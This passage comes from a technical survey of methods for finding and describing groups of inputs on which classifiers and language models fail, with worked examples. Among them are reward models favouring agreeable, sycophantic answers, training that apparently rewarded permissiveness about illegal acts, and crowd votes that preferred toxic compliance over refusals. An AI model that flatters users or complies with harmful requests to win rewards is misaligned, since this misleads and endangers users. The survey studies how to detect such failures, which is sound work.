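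In these experiments, every method did worse when a classifier had two or three weak slices instead of one, and many of the failures came from merging separate slices into a single group. Most methods also did worse on slices with narrower definitions. A deployed language model probably has many weaknesses, some of them narrow, so recovery rates from tests with a single planted slice are likely too optimistic.

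### Rewarding compactness directly

Yu and colleagues' method makes coherence part of the objective. It connects each item to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A slice's "manifold compactness" is the average number of these neighbours that its members have within the slice. Unlike Spotlight's ball, the slice can be long or curved, provided its members have close neighbours within it.

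The program chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each item, to solve:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first sum rewards including items with high loss. The second rewards including neighbours together, since qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is among the nearest neighbours of item i and 0 otherwise. λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two, and the constraint limits the slice to a share α of the n items. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a failure has a loss of 1. An isolated failure would add 1 to the total. A successful request would add 1.2 if it and six members of the slice were all among one another's nearest neighbours. The method would then choose the successful request over the isolated failure, which keeps the items in the slice similar.

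Yu and colleagues tested this method on 886 published settings from Domino's benchmark. For each method, they took the ten items it ranked highest in its slice and counted how many belonged to the planted slice. The table compares their results for rare slices with those of Plumb and colleagues.

| Method | Planted slices found, synthetic images | Planted slices found, photographs | Correct items among the top ten, rare slices |
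|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 52.5% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 28.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18.1% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | Not tested | Not tested | 61.1% |

PlaneSpot came first in one comparison and last in the other, but the two used different criteria. Plumb and colleagues required a method to cover most of a planted slice, while Yu and colleagues looked only at the highest-ranked items. Domino, Edisa, PlaneSpot and the compactness method each also did best overall in the comparison its own designers ran. A developer has little reason to trust any one ranking, and could reasonably run several methods and check their slices on new data.

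The compactness method also produced one of the few results that bear on safety. Yu and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments. It caught 61.2% of the toxic comments in the test data, but only 25.2% of those in the slice their method found and 56.1% of those in Domino's slice. To see what the comments in their slice had in common, the team gave ChatGPT ten of them and ten others, then checked its answer by reading comments themselves. Most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, which the classifier seemed to associate with harmlessness. Modern safety classifiers could have a similar weakness, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

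Compactness measures only closeness in the embedding, so it is an indirect sign of coherence. Yu and colleagues found that compactness rose, as a measure of coherence should, when they narrowed a category, for example from blond people to blond men. A later user study examined how people interpret the slices that Domino and PlaneSpot return.

### What the embedding leaves out

All of these methods look for failures that lie close together in the embedding, so they can find only the patterns that the embedding represents. General-purpose text embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about. They will place questions about medicines near one another but may scatter failures that depend on grammar, tone or the length of a conversation.

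Suppose a tester writes requests on 100 topics and phrases each one in eight grammatical forms. The model fails on every request in one form and on none of the others. If the embedding groups the requests by topic, each group will have a failure rate of 12.5%, the same as the overall rate, so no group will stand out. Grouping them by form would produce one group with a failure rate of 100%. Raising γ would collect the failures in one cluster, but the embedding would not show what they had in common.

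In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in several grammatical forms without changing their meaning. The refusal rate varied with the form in all 16 language models they tested. An embedding that captures only meaning would place all the versions of a request together, which is normally what its designers want.

The text experiments by Hua and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested whether the error slices contained unusually many sentences with particular surface or grammatical features, such as negation, the past tense or great length. On six datasets of general language tasks, the full version of Edisa linked an average of 64% of these features to at least one error slice, compared with 32% for a version that clustered on the embedding alone. Hua and colleagues suggest that the embedding-only version tended to group sentences by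 meaning, which split up errors that shared a grammatical feature.

An alternative is to use the tested model's own internal activity as the embedding. When Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the clustering method fixed and changed only the embedding, CLIP beat the classifier's own activity by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs, measured by the top ten items. The difference was much smaller for slices caused by misleading correlations. This makes sense because a classifier that uses eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses, but one that has never learned to recognise a rare kind of object may not represent it. A separate embedding is therefore better for finding failures that involve features a model hasn't learned, though the model's own activity can reveal what it wrongly relies on.

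d'Eon and colleagues raise a related concern about classifiers that learn shortcuts. If a classifier tells land birds from water birds by looking at the background, its internal activity will mostly represent backgrounds, and a search there will have trouble separating the birds.

A developer can also record the missing properties directly. A program can count the turns in a conversation, measure the length of a message, or detect its language and grammatical form. These values become columns in a table, which Slice Finder or a similar tool can search without an embedding. They can also help explain clusters, as in the experiments by Hua and colleagues. As with other metadata, this works only for properties that somebody has thought to record. Alternatively, a developer can group items by which models fail on them, regardless of their wording.

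### Letting a person decide what belongs together

It takes a person to identify which similarities matter to a developer, because an embedding doesn't distinguish them from the others. Zhang and colleagues based their November 2025 toxic-comment experiments on this idea. Each judgement of whether a comment belongs to a slice helps a small classifier recognise the rest.

Zhang and colleagues used the existing labels in Jigsaw, a public dataset, instead of a live annotator. They compared several rules for choosing the next comment. Picking one that the classifier was unsure about worked better than picking a varied set or picking at random.

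The method reached 85.8% accuracy on the "disagree" slice with 2% of the labels, but this result is hard to judge because the share of comments in the slice isn't reported. If 14.2% of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be just as accurate. If half of them did, 85.8% would be a real achievement. The published figure is also the highest test accuracy the method reached at any point, which tends to overstate its performance.

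Accuracy is as misleading for a rare slice as it is for a grader of rare failures. A developer looking for the dosage questions would learn more from the share of them that the program finds and the share of its selections that are dosage questions.

A simpler classifier reached high accuracy on the easier identity slices with only a few hundred labels, but it improved little on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. This fits the evidence about embeddings, since people can disagree with a comment on any subject.

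The experiments relied on slices that people had already defined. They measured only how well the program recognised members of a slice, not whether a toxicity classifier made more mistakes on them. A developer who has noticed a few bad answers to worried parents could use the method to find similar conversations, then measure the failure rate among them.

### Features from inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also tried a representation from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. At each point in a text, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

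x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features, but for any given text nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Slice discovery can use these features in place of the table columns that text lacks. If one feature is active on questions about doses and another on messages that express worry, a program can search for combinations of the two, much as Slice Finder searches for combinations of country and gender. Each slice would come with a draft description. The features could also cover properties that a topic embedding misses. Klerings and colleagues found features in a small model that were related to grammatical form and influenced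 whether the model refused.

The measured benefit so far is small. On the "disagree" slice, autoencoder features helped a simple classifier, which reached 83.0% accuracy with 1,000 labels, compared with 81.0% with 3,500 labels when it used the raw activity. A neural network was slightly less accurate with the features (82.2%) than with the raw activity (85.8%).

The features may also be unreliable. A feature can have a clear meaning but be inactive on many texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and checked whether the new texts also activated it. They examined 1,347 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B that an automated test had rated as easy to interpret. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a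 fifth or fewer.

The quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. On average, features were less sensitive in autoencoders that had more of them. Most of the easily interpreted features passed the test, but the researchers had first excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when the text was shortened, and the excluded features may well do worse.

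Suppose a "medicine dose" feature is active on only half of the 300 dosage questions. If it misses questions at random, the slice will still have a failure rate of about 20%, but the problem will look half as large as it is. If it mainly misses questions in which parents describe symptoms without naming a medicine, and the assistant fails most often on those, the slice's failure rate may look almost normal.

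A second problem is that autoencoders may not find the features a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four leading designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so the designs missed most of the rarer ones that a search for rare and dangerous behaviour would depend on.

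Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They held parts of each autoencoder at or near random values during training, which kept those parts from learning much. The restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how easily their features could be interpreted, 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to make targeted changes to the model. A feature with a convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept described.

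This is less of a problem for slice discovery than for attempts to explain how a model works. A feature is useful for slicing if it picks out a recognisable group of requests on which the model fails unusually often. A developer can check both properties on new requests. The partly random autoencoders would be a good baseline for this test, because if their features led to equally good slices, the trained ones would have added little.

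## Describing weak areas in words

A developer can't do much with a cluster of failures without knowing what they have in common. Domino picks the closest match from a fixed list of phrases, but a language model can write its own description. Some methods start with the failures, showing the language model failures next to successes and asking how they differ. Others have it describe every item first, group the descriptions, and only then check which groups the failures fall into.

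### Comparing failures with successes

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that later work calls TextDiff. A proposer, OpenAI's GPT-3, reads five texts from each of two sets and completes a sentence about how the sets differ, for example "is about sports". Thirty rounds with different samples produce 60 candidate descriptions. A verifier, a smaller question-answering model, then reads 400 random pairs with one text from each set and picks the text in each pair that better fits the description. The method keeps the descriptions that most reliably distinguish the two sets.

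The verifier is needed because the proposer is given so few texts. In the invented test of 10,000 requests, dosage questions make up 30% of the failures, so five randomly chosen failures will include at least two dosage questions only 47% of the time. The proposer will often describe something that a few texts share by chance.

Zhong and colleagues tried the method on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described the classes. A mid-sized GPT-3 alone produced a description close to the human one in 7% of tasks. With extra training and the verifier, it reached 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%. A chat assistant's failures are harder to describe because they usually have several causes, so no single short sentence fits them all.

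One of their examples does concern errors. On a dataset of spam messages, the method reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The team then gave a spam classifier ten of their own research messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after the team removed the links. A developer could check a description of an assistant's failures in the same way, by removing the described property from the requests and running them again.

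*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor, D5, which also takes a goal from the user, because two sets of texts differ in many ways and most of the differences are of no interest. With a goal in the prompt, 79% of the proposed descriptions were relevant to it, compared with 52% without one.

D5 scores each description h by its validity:

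V(h) = E[T(h, x) | x in set A] − E[T(h, x) | x in set B]

T(h, x) is how certain a reader is that h is true of the text x, from 0 to 1. If A holds the failures and B the successes, V is roughly the share of failures that fit the description minus the share of successes that fit it. This removes descriptions that are true of nearly everything. It doesn't measure how often the model fails on the texts that fit, as some invented descriptions of the 200 failures and 9,800 successes show:

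| Description | Failures that fit | Successes that fit | Validity | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for advice | 180 | 8,330 | 0.05 | 2.1% |
| Concerns health | 100 | 2,200 | 0.28 | 4.3% |
| Parent asks about a dose for a child | 60 | 240 | 0.28 | 20% |
| Parent asks about a dose for a newborn | 12 | 8 | 0.06 | 60% |

The dosage description has the same validity as "concerns health" but more than four times the failure rate. The newborn description has barely better validity than "asks for advice", yet it may be the most urgent of the four. A developer needs both numbers because validity favours descriptions that cover many failures, while ranking by failure rate alone would favour tiny groups.

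In one test, Zhong and colleagues built pairs of text sets with a known difference and a more obvious one meant to distract. With GPT-4 proposing candidates, D5 named the right difference 27% of the time, compared with 8% without the step that checks candidates against more texts. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still need that step.

The automatic check also scored findings too high. D5 compared the errors of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that informal language was more common among one model's errors than the other's. The automatic check gave this finding a validity of 0.24, while crowdworkers' judgements gave 0.08. Across the findings that people checked, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the automatic score is more useful for ranking candidates than for measuring the size of a difference. D5 also sometimes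 returned the same finding twice in different words, which can make one weakness look like several.

### Describing every item first

The other approach uses the failure labels only at the end. QualEval, a 2024 method, prompts a language model to list the capabilities that small batches of test items require. It merges the answers into a list of, say, 20 capabilities, scores how relevant each one is to every item, and assigns each item to two of them. The capabilities on which the evaluated model performs worst are the candidate weaknesses. The list has no subcategories, so a narrow weakness can go unnoticed within a broad capability.

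Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange the capabilities in a tree instead, with broad ones near the top and specific ones further down. EvalTree builds the tree in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each test item with a reference answer and writes a phrase for the skill the item requires. Its instructions are to leave out the particulars of the item.
2. The program computes an embedding of each phrase.
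3. The program divides the items into clusters, then divides each cluster again, and so on. It uses k-means, which places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. The program tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. If no division scores above zero, it stops there.
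4. Working upwards from single items, GPT-4o mini summarises the descriptions below each node into one that covers them all.

The tree doesn't depend on the model under test, so a developer can build it once and add results from any number of models. It also groups items by required skill rather than by wording, which helps when two differently worded problems need the same method.

Describing items by skill can omit details that matter for alignment, as can an embedding that mainly reflects topics. If the dosage question came from a frightened parent, the phrase might be "recommending a safe medicine dose", which doesn't mention the parent or the fear. A developer could change the instruction in the first step to ask for other details, such as the user's situation or what the user seems to want to hear.

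### Extracting the weak nodes

EvalTree next looks for nodes where accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ (tau) that the user chooses. Suppose τ is 40% and the model answers one question correctly at a node with 12 questions. If its true accuracy there were 40%, the probability of one or no correct answers would be:

P(X ≤ 1) = 0.6¹² + 12 × 0.4 × 0.6¹¹ ≈ 0.002 + 0.017 ≈ 0.02

This is below 0.05, the usual limit, so the node counts as weak under the test. With two correct answers, the probability would be 0.08 and the node would not count as weak, even though 17% accuracy looks poor.

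Passing isn't enough for a node to enter the final list. All its direct children with at least 20 items must pass too. Suppose the 12 questions are one of three groups under "geometry":

| Node | Questions | Correct | Probability of so few if accuracy were 40% | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 60 | 15 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Circles | 24 | 2 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| Angles | 24 | 12 | 0.89 | No |
| Solids | 12 | 1 | 0.02 | Yes |

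The model does badly on geometry overall but reasonably well on angles, so "geometry" would be too broad a description. The program moves down a level and returns "circles" and "solids", provided neither group has a large child that fails the test. If there had been only 19 questions about angles, the program would have ignored that group's result and returned "geometry".

EvalTree can extract nodes with as few as five items, but at a threshold of 40%, a node with five wrong answers out of five would not pass the test. The same problem arises with rare alignment failures. If a developer looks for nodes where more than 5% of responses are unacceptable, a group of 12 requests needs at least three failures to pass. The test can easily miss a small, dangerous group unless the developer writes more prompts like the ones in it.

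Zeng and colleagues also do not correct for testing many nodes at once, so some may pass by chance. They leave the user to account for this when choosing τ.

### Results on maths problems and user instructions

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and an updated TextDiff, in which GPT-4o read 50 failures and 50 successes. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 instructions from people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured accuracy on MATH and, on WildChat10K, how often GPT-4o mini preferred one small model's response to another's.

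Each method proposed weaknesses from one part of the data, and GPT-4o mini picked out the items in the other part that matched each description. The tested models did worst on the items that matched EvalTree's descriptions, on both datasets and regardless of how many weaknesses the methods had to list.

To see whether the methods also missed weaknesses, the team simulated a model with ten known ones. It answered an ordinary maths question correctly with probability 0.7. In the most sharply defined version, each planted weakness that applied to a question multiplied this by 0.2, so one weakness lowered the probability to 0.14 and two lowered it to 0.028. With ten descriptions per method, the results for this version were:

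| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of questions matching a description that belonged to a planted weakness, averaged over the descriptions. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that matched at least one description, averaged over the ten weaknesses. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

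QualEval's recall is nearly perfect because its descriptions are so broad. For example, "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" fits most maths problems. One planted weakness concerned Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree's description included those formulas by name, while the other two methods returned broader descriptions of equations and their roots.

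EvalTree has the best F1 but the lowest recall, missing almost a fifth of the affected questions on average. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but in a safety test a developer might reasonably accept some false leads to avoid missing a dangerous group. The planted weaknesses were also skills, which EvalTree is built to describe, so the test can't show how it would handle a failure that depends on tone or on what the user believes.

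EvalTree also uses language models less. When each method had to list 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff used them about 20 times as much as EvalTree, and QualEval about eight times as much. EvalTree makes roughly one call per item to describe it, plus a smaller number to summarise the nodes. TextDiff has to check every item against every candidate weakness, and QualEval has to score every item for every capability.

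The descriptions also helped to improve models. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 training examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Training on them raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the same number of examples about maths in general. On DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. When EvalTree built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, accuracy on DS-1000 reached only 33.4%, although accuracy on MATH was slightly higher.

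These experiments mostly measure capability and preference. A wrong answer to a maths problem is not a lie, and a judge's choice of the better of two responses does not show whether either was harmful. The experiments still give some reason to think that EvalTree could describe alignment failures that vary with the skill a request calls for, provided the labels are good.

### Weak nodes caused by the voters

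One result involves safety, and the labels were the problem in that case. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 Chatbot Arena instructions and ranked 64 models at each node, using people's votes between pairs of responses. They then looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B at a node called "facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". All four models date from 2023, and Zephyr and Alpaca were much weaker overall. Taken at face value, the result would mean GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were bad at sensitive communication.

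Another possible explanation is the higher share of toxic instructions at this node. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the instructions there as toxic, compared with 4.72% across the whole dataset. The real shares are probably higher, since the tool tends to miss toxic text. The stronger models often refused toxic requests, and voters often preferred a model that complied.

Zeng and colleagues checked this on pairs in which the tool flagged one response as toxic and not the other:

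| Outcome of the vote | All of Chatbot Arena | This node |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic response won | 50.89% | 86.84% |
| Toxic response won or tied | 71.98% | 97.37% |

The figures for the node match 33 and 37 out of 38, so they may be based on very few pairs. It is still striking that the non-toxic response won only about 28% of the time across the whole dataset.

EvalTree had found a fault in the votes. The node was a real group of similar requests, and the strong models did lose there, but often because they had refused a toxic request. A developer who trained the model to win those votes would have made it more willing to produce toxic text. Fresh votes from the same kind of voter would have confirmed the weakness, as in the crime-story example.

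### Descriptions that don't match their group

The name of that node doesn't show that it contains many toxic requests. GPT-4o mini had described the skill each request called for, and responding well to a toxic request presumably calls for ethical communication. Each summary further up the tree then had to cover everything below it, which tends to make the wording more general. People had to read the instructions to learn that many of them were toxic.

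A description can also fit many items outside its group. EvalTree groups items by the similarity of their skill phrases and writes each node's description afterwards. Suppose a node described as "advising on medicines" holds 40 requests, and the assistant fails on 12 of them. If 400 requests in the whole dataset fit that description and the assistant fails on 20, the failure rate is 30% for the node but only 5% for the description. The developer has found a weak group, but the description is too broad to identify it. Having a grader check every request against the description, including those where the assistant succeeded, will reveal this gap in failure rates.

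A description can also be too narrow. Zhong and colleagues found that their proposer sometimes described just one text in the sample. A phrase such as "asks about ibuprofen for a two-year-old after a vaccination" may be true of a few failures and of no successes, yet the assistant may do just as badly with other medicines and other ages. Failure rates on the existing data can't reveal this if the data contains no similar questions about those medicines and ages. The developer can test for it by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the assistant still fails.

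A description may also be accurate and still not identify the cause. For example, a model might fail more often on dosage questions only because they tend to be long. Both TextDiff and D5 find properties that occur together with failure, but showing that a property contributes to failure requires an experiment like the one with the hyperlinks.

### Describing what training rewarded

Proposing descriptions and checking them can also be used to study how training changes a model. In alignment training, a developer often adjusts the assistant so that a reward model gives its responses higher scores. These scores come without explanations, and they may reward something the developer didn't intend. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which tries to put these hidden objectives into words.

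Obj-Disco approximates the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y) + c

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x. Each rᵢ is an LLM grader's score for how strongly the response shows one objective, such as "increase response length". The weight of that objective is wᵢ, and c is a constant. The user chooses k, the number of objectives.

The program adds objectives one at a time. It samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 whose rewards the current sum explains worst. Copies of the assistant saved at successive points in training respond to these prompts. A language model reads the responses and proposes objectives that would account for the changes in them. The program selects the one that most improves the approximation. It keeps that objective only if different graders score it similarly and its average score follows a smooth trend during training.

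To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the discovered objectives instead of the original reward. In their main experiments, these models earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly.

For their safety case, they trained Qwen3-4B on conversations designed to test harmlessness, using a helpfulness reward model that they expected might also encourage bad behaviour such as sycophancy. One run of Obj-Disco returned three objectives: more specific and clearer practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). Other runs returned objectives for more biased language or more explicit personal details. None of these examples includes flattery or undue agreement, so the case is evidence about permissiveness more than sycophancy.

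The team ran each method 34 times and had an LLM grader decide whether any of the objectives it returned was clearly misaligned:

| Method | Runs with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 objectives prepared beforehand | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 32.4% |
| Choosing from 3 objectives prepared beforehand | 23.5% |
| Iter-Filter, which proposes many objectives and filters them | 20.6% |
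| Asking a language model once for a list | 0% |

Obj-Disco did clearly better than the last three methods. Its lead over the list of 15 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), and the advantage of choosing prompts by their unexplained reward is borderline significant (p = 0.051). About four runs in ten returned nothing misaligned, so a developer should run the method several times before concluding that a reward is safe.

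The grader judged only the wording of the objectives, but a follow-up experiment gives some evidence that the objectives reflected the training. The team replaced an objective about describing illegal activities in more detail with one about giving less help with harmful acts, then retrained the model on the revised set. None of ten further runs returned a misaligned objective.

People found the objectives hard to recognise. Participants saw sample responses that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective, and they picked the right description out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another study, people's scores for how well responses met an objective correlated at only about 0.5 with the LLM grader's. Readers can apply a description differently even when it is easy to read.

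Obj-Disco also requires the reward scores and several saved copies of the model, which outside testers rarely have. It finds changes in the model's tendencies, but these may not be confined to one region of inputs. Suppose training raises the share of permissive answers from 10% to 20%. The increase could be the same on every topic, leaving no error slice to find. Or the share could stay at 10% for most requests but rise to 60% for the one-fifth that concern medicines. Obj-Disco could return the same phrase, "increase permissiveness", in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer could turn the phrase into instructions for a grader, label the final model's responses with it, and search those labels for slices.

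## Inferring groups in which a learned rule breaks down

Another approach starts from a rule that a model has learned and looks for data on which the rule fails, whereas the methods described so far look for inputs that resemble one another or fit the same description. It comes from invariant learning, a branch of machine learning based on the idea that a trustworthy rule should hold in every environment. An environment is a part of the data that comes from particular conditions, such as X-rays from one hospital or ratings from one group of users. Most of the evidence comes from image and toxicity classifiers, but researchers have also applied the idea to training chat assistants.

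### Rules that hold in every environment

A common test is Waterbirds, a set of photographs made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier can do well by using only the background, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. Suppose the developer also had photographs in which the background matched the bird only half the time. Comparing the two sets would show that the background is an unreliable guide, while the bird's shape is reliable in both.

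The invariance condition states this formally:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

Here y is the correct label, and e₁ and e₂ are any two environments. Φ(x) (phi) is the model's representation of the input x, meaning the information it keeps, and h is one value of that representation. The condition requires inputs with the same representation to have the same average label in every environment. With equal numbers of each kind of bird, a model that keeps only the background breaks this condition, because a bird over land has a 5% chance of being a waterbird in the first set and a 50% chance in the second.

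Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to respect this condition by minimising:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖ ], with w fixed at 1

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model's outputs are multiplied by w, so raising w makes the model more confident. The symbol ∇_w means the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as w changes. If the model's confidence is right for an environment, the slope there is zero. If the model is too confident in one environment and too cautious in another, both slopes add to the penalty.

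IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, and usually nobody has recorded this.

### How EIIL infers the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the same penalty in reverse to find the environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model as a reference, then freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities until the penalty is as large as possible.
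3. Freeze the split and train a new model to do well in both environments.

In the second step, the program maximises:

‖∇_w R̃ᵉ(w·Φ̃, q)‖, where R̃ᵉ(w·Φ̃, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Φ̃ is the frozen reference model, N is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss on one example, and qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e. Only the probabilities qᵢ(e) change, so the program searches for the split on which the reference model's rule looks least stable. The third step can use IRM or another method, such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

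### A reward model that relies on agreement

Suppose a developer is building a reward model from 100 comparisons. In each one, a person chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and the agreeing answer wins 80 times. A reference model that has learned only to favor agreement will give the agreeing answer an 80% chance of winning in every comparison, so it will pick the wrong winner in the 20 comparisons where the agreeing answer lost.

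An 80% chance corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. With the usual logarithmic loss, raising w slightly lowers the loss on each of the 80 correct comparisons at a rate of 1.39 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28. It raises the loss on each of the 20 wrong ones at a rate of 1.39 × 0.8 ≈ 1.11. Both totals come to about 22.2, so they cancel, and the model looks perfectly calibrated on the whole dataset. The result depends on how the program divides the comparisons:

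| First group | Second group | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right, 10 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong | 0 and 0 |
| 60 right | 20 right, 20 wrong | −0.17 and +0.17 |
| 80 right | 20 wrong | −0.22 and +0.22 |

The last split gives the largest penalty, because moving any comparison to the other group would bring both slopes closer to zero. The agreeing answer always wins in one group and always loses in the other, so a new model that must do well in both has to use something other than agreement, such as accuracy.

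The split gives the developer a list of 20 comparisons to read, but no explanation. Perhaps in 15 of them the user had said something false, and people chose the answer that corrected it. In the other five, people might have clicked on the wrong answer. EIIL would put all 20 in the same group.

The developer also has to work out which rule the reference model learned, because agreeing answers may be longer or warmer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models represent flattery and excessive length in nearly the same way, and that training an assistant to exploit one also increases the other. A developer could test whether the rule depends on agreement or length by comparing agreeing and disagreeing answers of the same length.

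The inferred group isn't yet a slice that the developer can apply to new requests, because membership depends on which answer won, and nobody knows that in advance. Somebody has to find a property of the requests themselves, such as "the user states a false belief". If 25 of the 100 comparisons fit that description, including the 15 above, the agreement rule fails on 60% of those 25 and on about 7% of the other 75. The description would then define a useful error slice if the difference held up on new data.

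Real reward models have this weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each of many prompts in which the user had a misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

### Results on images and comments

Creager and colleagues first tested EIIL on coloured digits. The classifier had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The dataset's designers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that identified every digit correctly by its shape would score only 75%. The table also covers Waterbirds and a set of online comments, where classifiers tend to associate mentions of certain identities with toxicity. For these two datasets, the table gives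 accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Data | Ordinary training | EIIL | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic comments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On the digits, the inferred environments worked slightly better than the original ones, which differed only modestly in how well colour predicted the label. The comments are the closest of the three to a safety problem. There, EIIL closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary training and training with known groups, using a faster version that separated the reference model's mistakes from its correct answers. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%.

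These gains may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Creager and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the training settings for the comments, which requires knowing the groups in a validation set. They also cite a benchmark study in which no invariant learning method consistently beat ordinary training when settings were chosen carefully.

In Waterbirds, one inferred environment contained most of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. Creager and colleagues suggest that environment inference could reveal a model's weak subgroups, but leave this for later work.

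### GEORGE and Just Train Twice

Two methods from the same period also use an ordinary model's behaviour to form groups, then train a second model. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, GEORGE, which clusters the examples in each class by the first model's internal features, then uses group DRO to improve the second model's performance on the worst cluster. Its groups reflect similarity between examples, so they are easier to interpret than a list of mistakes.

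In photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a group that its designers hadn't specified. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE further divided the images without patches and found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The ordinary classifier scored 0.957 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.875 on the group that needed biopsies. Retraining barely changed that score, to 0.876, so on this dataset GEORGE helped find a weakness but not fix it.

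The clusters can also understate a weakness. On Waterbirds, an ordinary model's accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% on GEORGE's worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group.

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't look for similarity at all. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly, collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model to minimise:

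λ Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ

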